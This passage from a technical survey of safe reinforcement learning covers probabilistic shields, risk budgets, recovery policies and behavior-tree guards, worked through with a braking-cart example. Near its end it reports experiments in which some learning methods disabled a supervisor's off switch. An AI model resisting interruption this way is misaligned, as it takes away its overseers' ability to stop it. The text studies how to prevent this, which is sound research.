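From (6, 3), the cart stays on the track only if the brakes work three times in a row, so its probability of staying safe is 0.95³ = 0.857. From (6, 2), it has more room. If the brakes work, the cart reaches (7, 1), from which only three further failures in a row cause a fall. If they fail, it reaches (8, 2) and needs two successes. The probability of staying safe is therefore

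0.95 × 0.999875 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.995.

In general, if S(p, v) is the probability that a braking cart never falls,

S(p, v) = 0.95 S(p + v − 1, v − 1) + 0.05 S(p + v, v) for v ≥ 1,

with S = 1 for a cart standing on the track and S = 0 off the track. The risk of a fall is 1 − S.

| Cell | Risk at speed 1 | Risk at speed 2 | Risk at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | below 0.001% | 0.013% | 0.96% |
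| 4 | below 0.001% | 0.025% | 5.5% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 0.26% | 10.0% |
| 6 | below 0.001% | 0.50% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 0.013% | 5.2% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.25% | 9.8% | 100% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |

The guard designed for perfect brakes lets the learner drive at (3, 2). The learner may accelerate to (6, 3), where the guard brakes, and the cart falls in one run out of seven. This is the "safe run" from the introduction. The guard's proof relied on braking to keep the cart inside the 36 states, but a brake failure can now take it outside them.

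A new safety condition can limit the risk of a fall by letting the learner drive only in states where every action leaves that risk at 1 percent or less. The learner can then drive in 15 states instead of 24, but the guard still cannot guarantee that the cart will never fall.

Safety claims about such a cart differ in strength, and readers can easily miss the difference when a summary just calls a method "safe".

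| Kind of claim | Example for the cart | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Certain under a model | The cart never falls | The brakes never fail |
| Probable under a model | From (6, 2), a braking cart falls with probability 0.5% | The brakes fail independently, 5% of the time |
| Probable given enough data | With 95% confidence, that probability is below 0.9% | 1,000 brake tests, 50 of them failures, on brakes like these |
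| Only measured | The cart did not fall in 100 runs | Nothing, but it covers only those runs |

The last claim is weak because a cart with a 0.5 percent risk of falling per run completes 100 runs without a fall about 61 percent of the time.

### A risk threshold for each decision

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields for random environments. They define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the machine takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

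risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · (lowest achievable risk from s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action passes, it allows only those with the lowest risk.

With δ = 1 percent, the shield blocks acceleration at (3, 2), which has a risk of 14.3 percent, but allows coasting to (5, 2), with a risk of 0.26 percent. At (5, 2) it now blocks coasting as well, because coasting to (7, 2) has a risk of 5.2 percent. Even if the brakes work every time, the cart needs six steps instead of four to land on cell 8. In six of the 36 states, including (6, 3), even braking exceeds the threshold, so the shield falls back on braking as the least risky action. A cart that starts elsewhere reaches those six states only if its brakes fail.

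*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier design that compares each action with the safest one available. The safest action always passes, so this shield needs no fallback. But a relative limit can be far too strict if it is a factor, such as "at most ten times the lowest risk". A cart standing at (0, 0) has a risk of zero, so the limit is also zero and the shield forbids acceleration. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in its experiments. In each environment, some policy could avoid all risk, so the factor rule allowed no risky choice.

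### From one decision to a whole run

Neither kind of threshold bounds the risk of a whole run. The risk formula assumes that the agent acts safely after the current action, but a learning agent can keep taking risks. If it takes 100 independent risks of 1 percent each, the probability that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

The cart can exceed its threshold on a single trip. Let it start at (0, 2) and accelerate to (3, 3), which has a risk of 0.96 percent. It then brakes to (5, 2) and (6, 1) and coasts through (7, 1) to (8, 1), where it brakes to a stop. Every one of these choices passes the 1 percent test. Counting the brake failures along the way, the risk of the trip is

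0.05 × 0.1426 + 0.95 × (0.05 × 0.0524 + 0.95 × 0.0025) = 0.0119,

or 1.19 percent.

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive. A shield is safe if every policy it shields stays within the risk limit for the whole run, and maximally permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state environment in which no shield has both.

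Their proof uses an example in which a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of an accident is 50 percent. A policy that picks the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, so a maximally permissive shield must allow it, whichever room that is. But the shield observes only what the policy does in the room the robot has entered, so it cannot distinguish these two policies from a third that picks the fatal action in both rooms. If the shield allows both fatal actions, the third policy always ends in an accident.

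So an engineer has to give up part of one property, and Heck and colleagues describe several ways to do it. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have behaved as safely as possible in every branch the robot did not enter. It never blocks a safe policy, but it lets the third policy through. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. It is safe, but in their experiments it was as restrictive as a classical shield. A saturated shield fixes in advance what it will allow, for example the fatal action in the left room only. It is safe, and it cannot allow any other policy without breaking the limit.

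An engineer can approximate a saturated shield step by step. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds choices from recorded runs, keeping each one only if the worst policy the shield then allows still meets the safety limit. The engineer can do this in advance from a log or let the shield update itself between runs. The shield must not update during a run because, in an example where a robot enters one of several rooms, it would then permit the fatal action in whichever room the robot entered.

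Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models with up to 87,000 states. One was of a delivery drone that had an accident in 24 percent of runs under a policy that ignored safety. The table shows the probability of an accident and the share of the policy's choices that each shield left unchanged.

| Shield | Accidents, 5% limit | Unchanged, 5% limit | Accidents, 20% limit | Unchanged, 20% limit |
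|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on the risk each decision adds | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Updated between runs | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The limit on each decision was either almost as strict as the classical shield or had no effect. The constructed shields used most or all of the permitted risk, but they need recorded runs that resemble later ones. For a drone that acted at random, the shield built from a log changed at least as many choices as the classical one. All these results are probabilistic and depend on a model that the engineer must know exactly.

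### Shields built from sampled probabilities

Engineers rarely know a failure rate exactly, but they can estimate it by testing the brakes and counting failures. Treating that estimate as the true rate is dangerous. If the cart's brakes fail 5 percent of the time, 100 tests would produce at most one failure in about 4 percent of cases. A shield using that estimate would let the cart roll to (9, 1) at an apparent risk of 1 percent or less, when the real risk is 5 percent.

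*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range calculated from the counts that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges. If 5 of 100 brake tests fail, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 11.3 percent, and the risk at (6, 2) could be as high as 2.5 percent. With 50 failures in 1,000 tests, the upper end falls to 6.5 percent and the worst-case risk at (6, 2) falls to 0.85 percent, so a shield with a 1 percent limit can let the cart go there.

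To bound the risk of the whole run, the shield carries a *violation budget* y, the probability of a violation that it can still permit. Before each action, it assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest worst-case risk from that state, and together they must satisfy

max Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) ≤ y,

where the maximum runs over all probabilities in the intervals. The policy may also randomise between actions, in which case the limit applies to the average.

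The cart again attempts its trip from (0, 2), with a failure rate of exactly 5 percent and a budget of 1 percent. At (3, 3), the shield must reserve 14.3 percent for the case that the brakes fail and the cart ends up at (6, 3). Because this case has a probability of 5 percent, it uses 0.71 percentage points of the budget, which leaves 0.30 percent at (5, 2). After the next braking step, the budget at (6, 1) is 0.04 percent. That is enough to coast to (7, 1) but not to (8, 1), which needs 0.25 percent. The shield therefore prevents the trip that a limit on each decision allowed.

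Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the risk limit for all probabilities in the intervals, and hence for the real ones if the intervals contain them. Under further conditions, the best return behind the shield approaches that of the best safe policy as the number of samples grows. Enough data makes this result probable, but counts alone are not sufficient, because no number of samples can prove that a transition never happens. The engineer must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any of them can have. The method also needs a simulator that can sample every action in every state. If the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, the confidence level does not apply to the real cart.

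The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, with an overall confidence of 95 percent and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. For Pacman, the shield's model left out the coins, which reduced it to 4,624 states. The robust shields met the required safety probability wherever they could be built, and their returns approached those of a shield built with perfect knowledge as the samples increased. With too few samples, the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the requirement in the slippery version of Pacman. Shields based on point estimates often earned high returns but frequently missed the requirement when samples were few.

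Four of the six environments required only a 50 percent probability of safety. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, which is too few episodes to check a 95 percent requirement closely. The safety guarantee comes from the theorem, and the measurements are consistent with it.

### Recovery policies and risk budgets

The recovery action can also be learned. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once, one for the task and a backup that minimises the probability of ever breaking the limit. At step t, the task policy's action goes ahead only if its risk is below a threshold εₜ, assuming the backup takes control afterwards. Otherwise the backup acts, as in the version of Simplex that checks the command.

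To keep the risk of the whole run below ε, the step limits must add up to at most ε. Dividing ε equally is simple but strict. If ε is 1 percent over 100 steps, the limit for each step is 0.01 percent. The cart could then never choose to move past cell 6, since even (7, 1) has a risk of 0.013 percent. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running budget from which they subtract only the immediate risk of each step.

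Their safety theorem, as printed, does not guarantee that the total risk stays within ε. It requires the backup's risk from the start to be below ε and the step limits to add up to at most ε, but the two risks can add together. For example, suppose ε is 0.5 percent and the cart starts at (6, 2), where the braking backup has a risk of 0.499 percent. If the limit is 0.3 percent at the second step and zero at all others, the backup has to brake first. If the cart then reaches (7, 1), the task policy may coast to (8, 1) at a risk of 0.25 percent. The total risk is 0.725 percent, which exceeds ε. The bound holds if the sum of the backup's starting risk and all the step limits is at most ε.

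How strong the resulting claim is depends on how the method obtains its risk estimates:

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | Probable under a model, from the first step of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from visits | Probable given enough data |
| Model-free | A table of risks learned directly | Convergence in the limit, with no bound during training |

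The two learning modes also assume that an action's risk becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps H. For the model-based mode, the theorem requires on the order of (H/ε′)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ) visits to each state and action, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is the tolerated error and δ is the probability that the estimate is wrong. For the cart's 40 states and three actions, with H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 300 million visits to each state and action, ignoring a constant factor. The method may work with far fewer, but the theorem does not cover it until the learner has made those visits, which it has to do during training.

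Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier shield that also uses a known model and distributes a budget over the next states.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
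| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield on every task. The paper attributes this to ProbShield's larger set of choices, which makes learning harder. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, though within the reported margin of error.

For the submarine game Seaquest, neural networks that predict the game's future replaced the tables. Over five random seeds, this version earned higher returns than the other methods and had a low violation rate. The evidence for safety here is only experimental, because nobody has shown that the networks' predictions are accurate enough for the theorems to apply. One of the two safety rules also coincided with good play, and a learner without any safety mechanism rarely broke it.

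### Shielding whole manoeuvres

A risk estimate for one step can miss danger further ahead, but a long look-ahead requires a model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the safety of an *option*, a manoeuvre of several steps such as driving to the next intersection. A hand-written program gives the probability that each step is safe. The safety of the option is the product of these probabilities, averaged over the ways the manoeuvre can unfold. For example, an option with ten steps that are each 95 percent safe is about 60 percent safe.

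A critic, which is a table or neural network, learns this value from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the current state towards

P(safe|s, a) · [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P̂(safe|s′, o)],

where β(s′) is the probability that option o ends at the next state s′ and P̂ is the critic's present estimate. The shield then multiplies the learner's probability for each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to one.

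This makes dangerous options less likely but does not exclude them. If the learner gives a probability of 0.9 to an option that is 10 percent safe and 0.1 to one that is completely safe, the shield still picks the dangerous option 47 percent of the time. Ascari and colleagues prove that the safety value is well defined and that repeated updates with a known model would find it, if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. They do not prove a limit on violations, so their safety claim rests only on measurements.

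The tests of option shielding used LogiCity, a simulated city, with correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. On one map, the vehicle repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of following the new command, so braking just in front of pedestrians could fail. Over ten random seeds, option shielding had 75 percent fewer violations than a shield on single steps when the critic learned during training, and 98 percent fewer when the critic had learned beforehand. On a larger map without this inertia, the learners that chose single steps never learned to reach the goal, so a comparison with them is not very informative. Compared with an unshielded learner that used the same options, option shielding reduced violations by 87 percent when the critic learned during training.

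The advantage of training the critic beforehand depends on where its data come from. The critic learns what is dangerous from safety violations, which are harmless in a simulator but would have to happen on the road if the data came from a real vehicle.

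## Training a policy inside a guarded tree

When a guard takes over, the tree stops ticking the learner, which leaves a gap in the learner's record of what followed its last action. The gap does not affect a finished policy, which needs only the current state, but a policy in training learns from the consequences of its actions, so the engineer has to decide how to record the steps that the guard controlled.

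### A takeover in the learner's data

Suppose the cart receives a reward of −1 for each step until it lands on cell 8, which gives a reward of 10. At (4, 1) the learner accelerates to (6, 2). The guard brakes to (7, 1) and then to (7, 0), where the learner resumes. Its next action can land the cart on cell 8, so (7, 0) has a value of 10. The cart takes three steps, with a reward of −1 each, between the learner's choices at (4, 1) and (7, 0).

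Q-learning moves its estimate for accelerating at (4, 1) towards a target, which depends on how the program treats the takeover. With γ = 0.9, the targets are:

| Treatment | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode at the takeover | −1 | −1 |
| Skip to the state where control returns | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 | 4.58 |
| Ignore the gap | −1 + 0.9 × 10 | 8 |

The cart's real return is 4.58. If the learner coasts at (4, 1) instead, it can land on cell 8 at the third step without a takeover, for a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Coasting is therefore better, but a learner that ignores the gap prefers accelerating, because its target of 8 leaves out the two steps when the guard was braking. This error is easy to make by accident, because a program that stores a transition each time the tree ticks the learner will pair (4, 1) with (7, 0) as if one step connected them.

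Ending the episode when the guard takes over leads to the right choice at (4, 1) but the wrong one at (3, 2). In the safe run from the introduction, the learner accelerates from (3, 2) to (6, 3), and the guard's first braking step lands the cart on cell 8. Accelerating is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, but if the episode ends at (6, 3), the learner receives only the −1 and not the reward for landing. It then learns to avoid every takeover, and its fastest route from the start cell takes six steps instead of four.

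Skipping to the state where control returns is the standard treatment for options, the manoeuvres of several steps that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added to the usual model of reinforcement learning. If k steps pass between two choices, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state in which the learner chooses again. The program has to add up the discounted rewards while the guard is in control and count the steps.

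Pereira and Engel (2015) applied this model to behavior trees in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*. They treat a learning node as an option and conclude that higher-priority branches can interrupt it "without problem", but their experiments hardly test this. A simulated firefighter had to save victims, put out fires and move on to the next room. In the first experiment, every action finished within one tick, so no branch could interrupt another.

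In their second experiment, Pereira and Engel replaced the fixed order of the branches with a learning node that chose among them. The tree had called the right branch every time with the fixed order, but with the learning node the accuracy for saving victims was 97.4 percent, because the node had to learn the order by trial and error. A guard under such a node would sometimes not run when it was needed.

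### Paying the learner for a good handover

The program can also end the episode at a switch and still get the right target, if it adds the discounted value of the state where the guard takes over to the learner's last reward. With the guard in control, (6, 2) has the value −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, so the target for accelerating at (4, 1) is −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, the same as before.

*Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees* (Kartašev and Ögren, 2023) proves that this reward makes a chain of controllers optimal as a whole. If the next controller is hand-written, the chain is as good as it can be with that controller. The proof assumes that an optimal run crosses the boundary between two controllers only once, in one direction. A guard that returns control to the learner breaks this assumption, so the guard's value and the learner's value depend on each other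 and the program has to estimate them together.

Their experiment shows what can go wrong at a handover. A simulated ball had to roll up to a box and push it into a goal area. One controller handled the approach and another handled the push. They trained the approach controller either to arrive quickly or to arrive in a state that was valuable to the pushing controller, and tested each combination in 10,000 episodes.

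| Approach | Push | Success | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to arrive quickly | Learned | 95.20% | 248 |
| Paid the value at the handover | Learned | 99.86% | 204 |
| Trained to arrive quickly | Hand-written | 39.59% | 238 |
| Paid the value at the handover | Hand-written | 96.69% | 276 |

The hand-written push got worse as the approach improved, because the ball learned to arrive at high speed, which the push could not handle. A guard's recovery is usually a hand-written controller too. If the engineer has proved that the recovery works from every state in which the learner can hand over control, fast arrivals only waste time. If the recovery has only been tested in simulation, training may lead the learner to hand over in states the simulations never covered.

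### How interruptions bias a learner

A learner trained on a target that counts the guard's steps learns to take the guard into account, which is a mistake for some interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. If the robot's learning algorithm treats these shutdowns as part of the task, the robot has more reason to stay inside, although its owners still want the boxes carried in.

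They call a learner *safely interruptible* if it converges to the policy that would be best if no further interruption ever occurred. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the learner's policy π with another policy π_INT. In state s, the machine acts according to

θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s),

where I(s) gives the states that call for an interruption and θ is the probability that it then happens. In a guarded tree, I(s) is 1 wherever the safety condition fails, π_INT is the recovery action and θ is 1.

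Interruptions can bias the learner, depending on the target it learns from. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimated value among the learner's possible next actions, even if the machine did something else, so interruptions don't enter it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the machine actually took next, which may be an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong construct a task with γ = 0.5 in which the first choice is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If interruptions follow the first choice at least half the time, its value falls below 1.75, and Sarsa learns to prefer the second. They correct Sarsa by drawing the next action in the target from the learner's own policy, whatever the machine did.

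For both Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa, the proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, so interruptions must sometimes fail to happen, and θ can approach 1 only in the limit. One of the paper's schedules sets θ = 1 − c′/√n after n visits to a state. With c′ = 1, a guard would still have a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a failed check on the hundredth visit. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a guard that protects a real cart has to act every time, so the proof does not cover it.

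*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any mechanism that changes a learner's actions.

| Method | What the method learns from | Response to changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action by its own estimates | Ignores them |
| Corrected Sarsa | A next action drawn from its own policy | Ignores them |
| Ordinary Sarsa | The next action actually executed | Takes account of later changes, but not of a change to the current action |
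| Evolution strategies | The total reward of whole policies | Takes account of all of them |

They tested these methods on two tasks adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In the first task, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent had already disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two methods learned to disable it. In the second task, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa drank it, and the other two did not. It is therefore desirable for an agent to ignore changes to its actions when a person may need to stop it, but harmful when the change is lasting damage.

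A learner that ignores a permanent guard plans badly, because the guard is a lasting part of the machine's environment. At (4, 1), this learner accelerates and takes four steps to land, while a learner trained on the target that counts the guard's steps coasts and lands in three. An engineer should therefore use that target when the guard will stay in place after training, but leave human interruptions out of it.

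*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice of how control passes between parts of a policy, during training and after deployment, as largely overlooked. Even less theory exists for policy gradient algorithms, which many robotics projects use. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such algorithms can be made safely interruptible, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups them with Sarsa as algorithms that need modification to be safely interruptible.

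### Putting the tree's conditions into the reward

The engineer can also discourage takeovers directly. In *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning*, Kartašev, Salér and Ögren (2021) tried this in Project Malmö, a Microsoft platform for experiments in Minecraft. Their agent had to be safe from fire, safe from hostile creatures and not hungry, in that order of priority. They built its tree by *backward chaining*, which starts from the goals and replaces each unmet condition with a subtree that achieves it. For example, the agent needs food to stop being hungry. It can get food by killing a cow, which requires having a sword and being close to the cow.

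The method adds each action's *active constraint conditions* to that action's training. These are the conditions, apart from the action's own preconditions, that must hold for the tree to keep running the action. For chasing the cow, the conditions are that the agent is safe from fire and hostiles and has a sword. Having the materials for a sword is not included because it no longer matters once the agent has the sword.

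They trained two actions, fighting a hostile and chasing the cow, with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. The reward was 1,000 for reaching the action's goal and -0.1 for each step. They compared four ways of treating a broken condition. When a broken condition ended the episode, they did not reset the game. The rest of the tree repaired the condition, and a new episode began when the action ran again, so the policy trained on the states it would later encounter. After 2 million training steps per action, they ran each tree 1,000 times in two scenarios.

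| When a condition breaks during training | Near a hostile: runs with a broken condition | Near a hostile: steps | Hungry: runs with a broken condition | Hungry: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 20.8% | 446 | 100% | 952 |
| Penalty of 10 per step | 5.6% | 422 | 18.6% | 303 |
| Episode ends | 3.4% | 437 | 1.1% | 184 |
| Episode ends, with a penalty of 1,000 | 2.9% | 460 | 0% | 176 |

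In the hungry scenario, the agent trained without the conditions broke one in every run, and its conditions were broken for an average of 790 of its 952 steps. It took more than five times as long to finish as the agent trained with both measures. Near a hostile, an agent trained the same way broke a condition in a fifth of the runs, but the completion times hardly differed, because the agent could step out of a fire almost at once. A takeover delays the agent more when the tree needs longer to repair the condition.

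For the hungry scenario, the table lists "Safe from Fire" as the broken condition, but according to the text, the agent was delayed because hostiles noticed it and attacked. The table's label is probably a mistake, since 790 steps fit a long fight better than a brief contact with fire.

Ending the episode worked better than the penalty of 10, and doing both worked best. However, the combined setting also used a penalty 100 times larger, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from combining them. Kartašev and colleagues could use the larger penalty because the agent received it only once per episode. If the episode continued, the agent would receive it on every step until the condition held again, which they feared would make training unstable.

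### Loops between learner and guard

Training can also produce a learner that triggers its guard in an endless loop. Kartašev and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to chase a cow but has learned nothing about fire. If a fire lies between them, the agent runs towards the cow until it gets too close to the fire. The tree then switches to escaping, the agent backs away, and once it is safe it runs towards the cow again. Hysteresis, which keeps the guard in control for longer, would only lengthen each cycle, because the learner takes the same path every time.

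Ending the episode at a takeover can cause such a loop if the rewards have the wrong sign. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds nothing, and the way around the fire takes five steps. With γ = 0.9, the detour has a return of −4.10. Running straight into the guard ends the episode after one step, for a return of −1, so the agent learns to do that instead. The guard then moves the agent back, a new episode starts, and the agent runs into the guard again. Kartašev and colleagues avoided this with the reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal, which the agent lost if it triggered a takeover.

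If the program instead carries the negative rewards through each takeover, an endless loop has a return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the detour is clearly better. The engineer can also penalize the takeover heavily enough to make the detour better. In either case, the learner has to trigger the guard repeatedly before it learns to stay away. The penalty also has the weaknesses discussed at the start.

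### Convergence sets

Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, remove the actions that lead to such loops before the learner can try them. Their method uses each action's *operating region* Ωᵢ, the set of states in which the tree runs action i. They number the actions in the order in which the task should progress. The *convergence set* of action i is

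Cᵢ = Ωᵢ ∪ Ωᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ S₀,

where S₀ is the set of states in which the whole tree succeeds. In words, Cᵢ contains the present stage of the task, all later stages and success.

If every action stays inside its convergence set and leaves its own operating region within a fixed time, the tree succeeds in finite time, because each switch leads to a later stage and there are finitely many stages. An action that leaves its convergence set undoes earlier work, which the tree has to repeat.

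The main example is a robot that fetches items in a warehouse. It moves to an item, grasps it, moves to the goal and places it there. Dropping the item on the way to the goal would return the robot to the grasping stage, so the convergence set rules out dropping it during that stage. The same controller moves the robot to the item, when it has nothing to drop, so the constraint depends on the stage and not on the controller.

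On the cart, these constraints are stricter than safety requires. If recovery is stage 1 and the learner is stage 2, the learner's convergence set contains only the states where it may drive and those where the cart has landed on cell 8. The constraints therefore forbid any action that triggers the guard without landing the cart on cell 8, including the acceleration from (3, 2) to (6, 3) in the safe run. The fastest route again takes six steps instead of four. The constraints are better suited to tasks where a takeover undoes progress, as it does when a robot drops an item, than to tasks where the recovery happens to help.

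### The feasibility equation

An action can leave the convergence set several steps after the learner chooses it, so the method has to look ahead. Let l(x) be 1 if state x is in the set and −1 if it is not. The *feasibility* V(x) is the lowest value of l that the machine will meet if it acts as well as possible from now on:

V(x) = min[ l(x), max V(f(x, u)) ], with the maximum over all actions u,

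where f gives the next state. For the cart's original limit, with the set of admissible states in place of the convergence set, V is 1 in exactly the 36 states that the earlier backward computation found.

A learner without a model can estimate the feasibility Q(x, u) of each action from recorded transitions, much as Q-learning estimates returns. Repeated updates with the equation above need not settle on one answer, so Rietz and colleagues use a discounted version from earlier work:

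Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min[ l(x), max Q(x′, u′) ],

where x′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions u′. A neural network learns to satisfy this equation on the recorded data, and the mask then allows every action with Q ≥ 0. For this threshold to work, l must be negative outside the set. With an ordinary indicator, which is 0 there, no correct value of Q would be negative and the mask would forbid nothing.

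The discount also limits how far ahead the mask can detect violations. If an action makes a violation unavoidable n steps later, and l is 1 until then, the action's feasibility is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is −0.8 when the violation is one step away but positive when it is seven or more steps away, in which case the mask would allow the action even if the network made no errors. With γ = 0.99, feasibility becomes positive at 69 steps. The discounted solution approaches the exact one only as γ approaches 1.

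Rietz and colleagues train the controllers in the order of the stages. For each one, they fit the feasibility network to all data collected so far, then train the controller with the resulting mask, using the masked policy gradient described earlier. If the first controller has a constraint, no data has been collected yet, so they need another source. In the warehouse, they took 5 million transitions from a run without constraints, compared with the 100 million they used to train the movement controller.

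### Results with a learned mask

The first test was a small two-dimensional world in which a point had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. A slope lay next to that region, and if the point stepped onto it, its actions had no effect and it slid into the unsafe region. The learned mask blocked the step onto the slope, which a mask that blocked only immediate violations would have allowed.

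With the mask, the goal controller converged after about 100,000 steps without any violations. With penalties instead, training took about a million steps and included violations at first. Without either, the goal controller kept driving the point up into the unsafe region, and the safety controller kept driving it back down. Even with the mask, only the goal controller's training was free of violations, because the feasibility network learned what was dangerous from data the safety controller had collected, and the tree runs that controller only in the unsafe region.

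In the warehouse simulation, the robot also had to keep away from a moving forklift whose behavior it did not know. It observed 37 continuous quantities and chose among 6,250 combinations of commands for its wheels, arm and suction cup. Rietz and colleagues trained the controllers separately with PPO and then ran the complete tree 1,000 times in a new arrangement. The condition "Have Item" means that the robot is holding the item, and "Safe" means that it is safe from the forklift.

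| Training | Success | Timeout | Failure | Steps to complete | Runs that broke Have Item | Runs that broke Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 3% | 19% | 1,187 | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No constraints, mask added afterwards | 44% | 31% | 25% | 2,782 | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalty | 83% | 1% | 16% | 1,155 | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalty, mask added afterwards | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1,208 | 1.1% | 27.3% |
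| Mask during training | 93% | 0% | 7% | 1,006 | 0% | 19.3% |

Adding the mask to controllers already trained without constraints nearly eliminated drops, but the success rate fell from 78 to 44 percent. Rietz and colleagues suggest that a controller may have learned to finish by dropping the item from too great a height. When the mask forbids this, such a controller has no other way to finish and runs out of time.

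The controllers trained with a penalty lost only one percentage point when the mask was added, probably because they had already learned to avoid most of the forbidden actions. An engineer who has to add a mask to a finished policy should therefore first check how often the policy chooses actions that the mask would remove. Training with the mask from the start gave the best result and shortened training for the placing controller from about 22 million steps to 13 million. The table does not show the variation between training runs.

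Even the best version broke the Safe condition in 19.3 percent of runs. The convergence theorem requires every action to stay inside its convergence set, and a network that learns feasibility from data cannot guarantee that. The forklift makes feasibility harder to estimate, because whether an action is safe depends on where the forklift goes next. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that data from ordinary exploration may not be enough to train a reliable mask.

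When the Safe condition fails, the tree in this example triggers an emergency stop, so a failure does not necessarily mean a collision. The mask made the robot need fewer of these stops, but when the network is wrong, only the hand-written check and the stop enforce the limit. An engineer who trains with a learned mask should therefore keep the guard in the tree and set its margin as if there were no mask.

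## Training a policy behind a shield or filter

A learner behind a shield or runtime assurance filter chooses an action at every step, so its training data don't have the gaps that a guard leaves. But when the safety layer replaces an action, the training program has to record the action the learner proposed, the one the machine executed, or both. That choice affects how well the policy learns and whether it can later operate without the safety layer.

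### Recording a replaced action

Suppose the cart's learner proposes to accelerate at (5, 2), but a post-posed shield brakes instead, taking the cart to (6, 1). Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step, all with (6, 1) as the next state. The task reward is r, and c is a penalty for the intervention.

| What the program records | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Accelerate | r |
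| Proposed action with a penalty | Accelerate | r − c |
| Executed action | Brake | r |
| Both, as two records | Accelerate; brake | r − c; r |

Recording the proposed action treats the shield as part of the environment. With the shield in place, accelerating at (5, 2) leads to (6, 1), so the learner gives accelerating and braking the same value. Recording the executed action describes the cart itself, because braking leads to (6, 1) with or without a shield. But the learner then gets no data about accelerating at (5, 2) and may keep proposing it.

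A penalty c breaks the tie between braking and accelerating at (5, 2). With the earlier reward of 10 for landing on cell 8 and γ = 0.9, braking is worth 9 and accelerating is worth 9 − c, so the learner will prefer braking for any positive c once its estimates are accurate.

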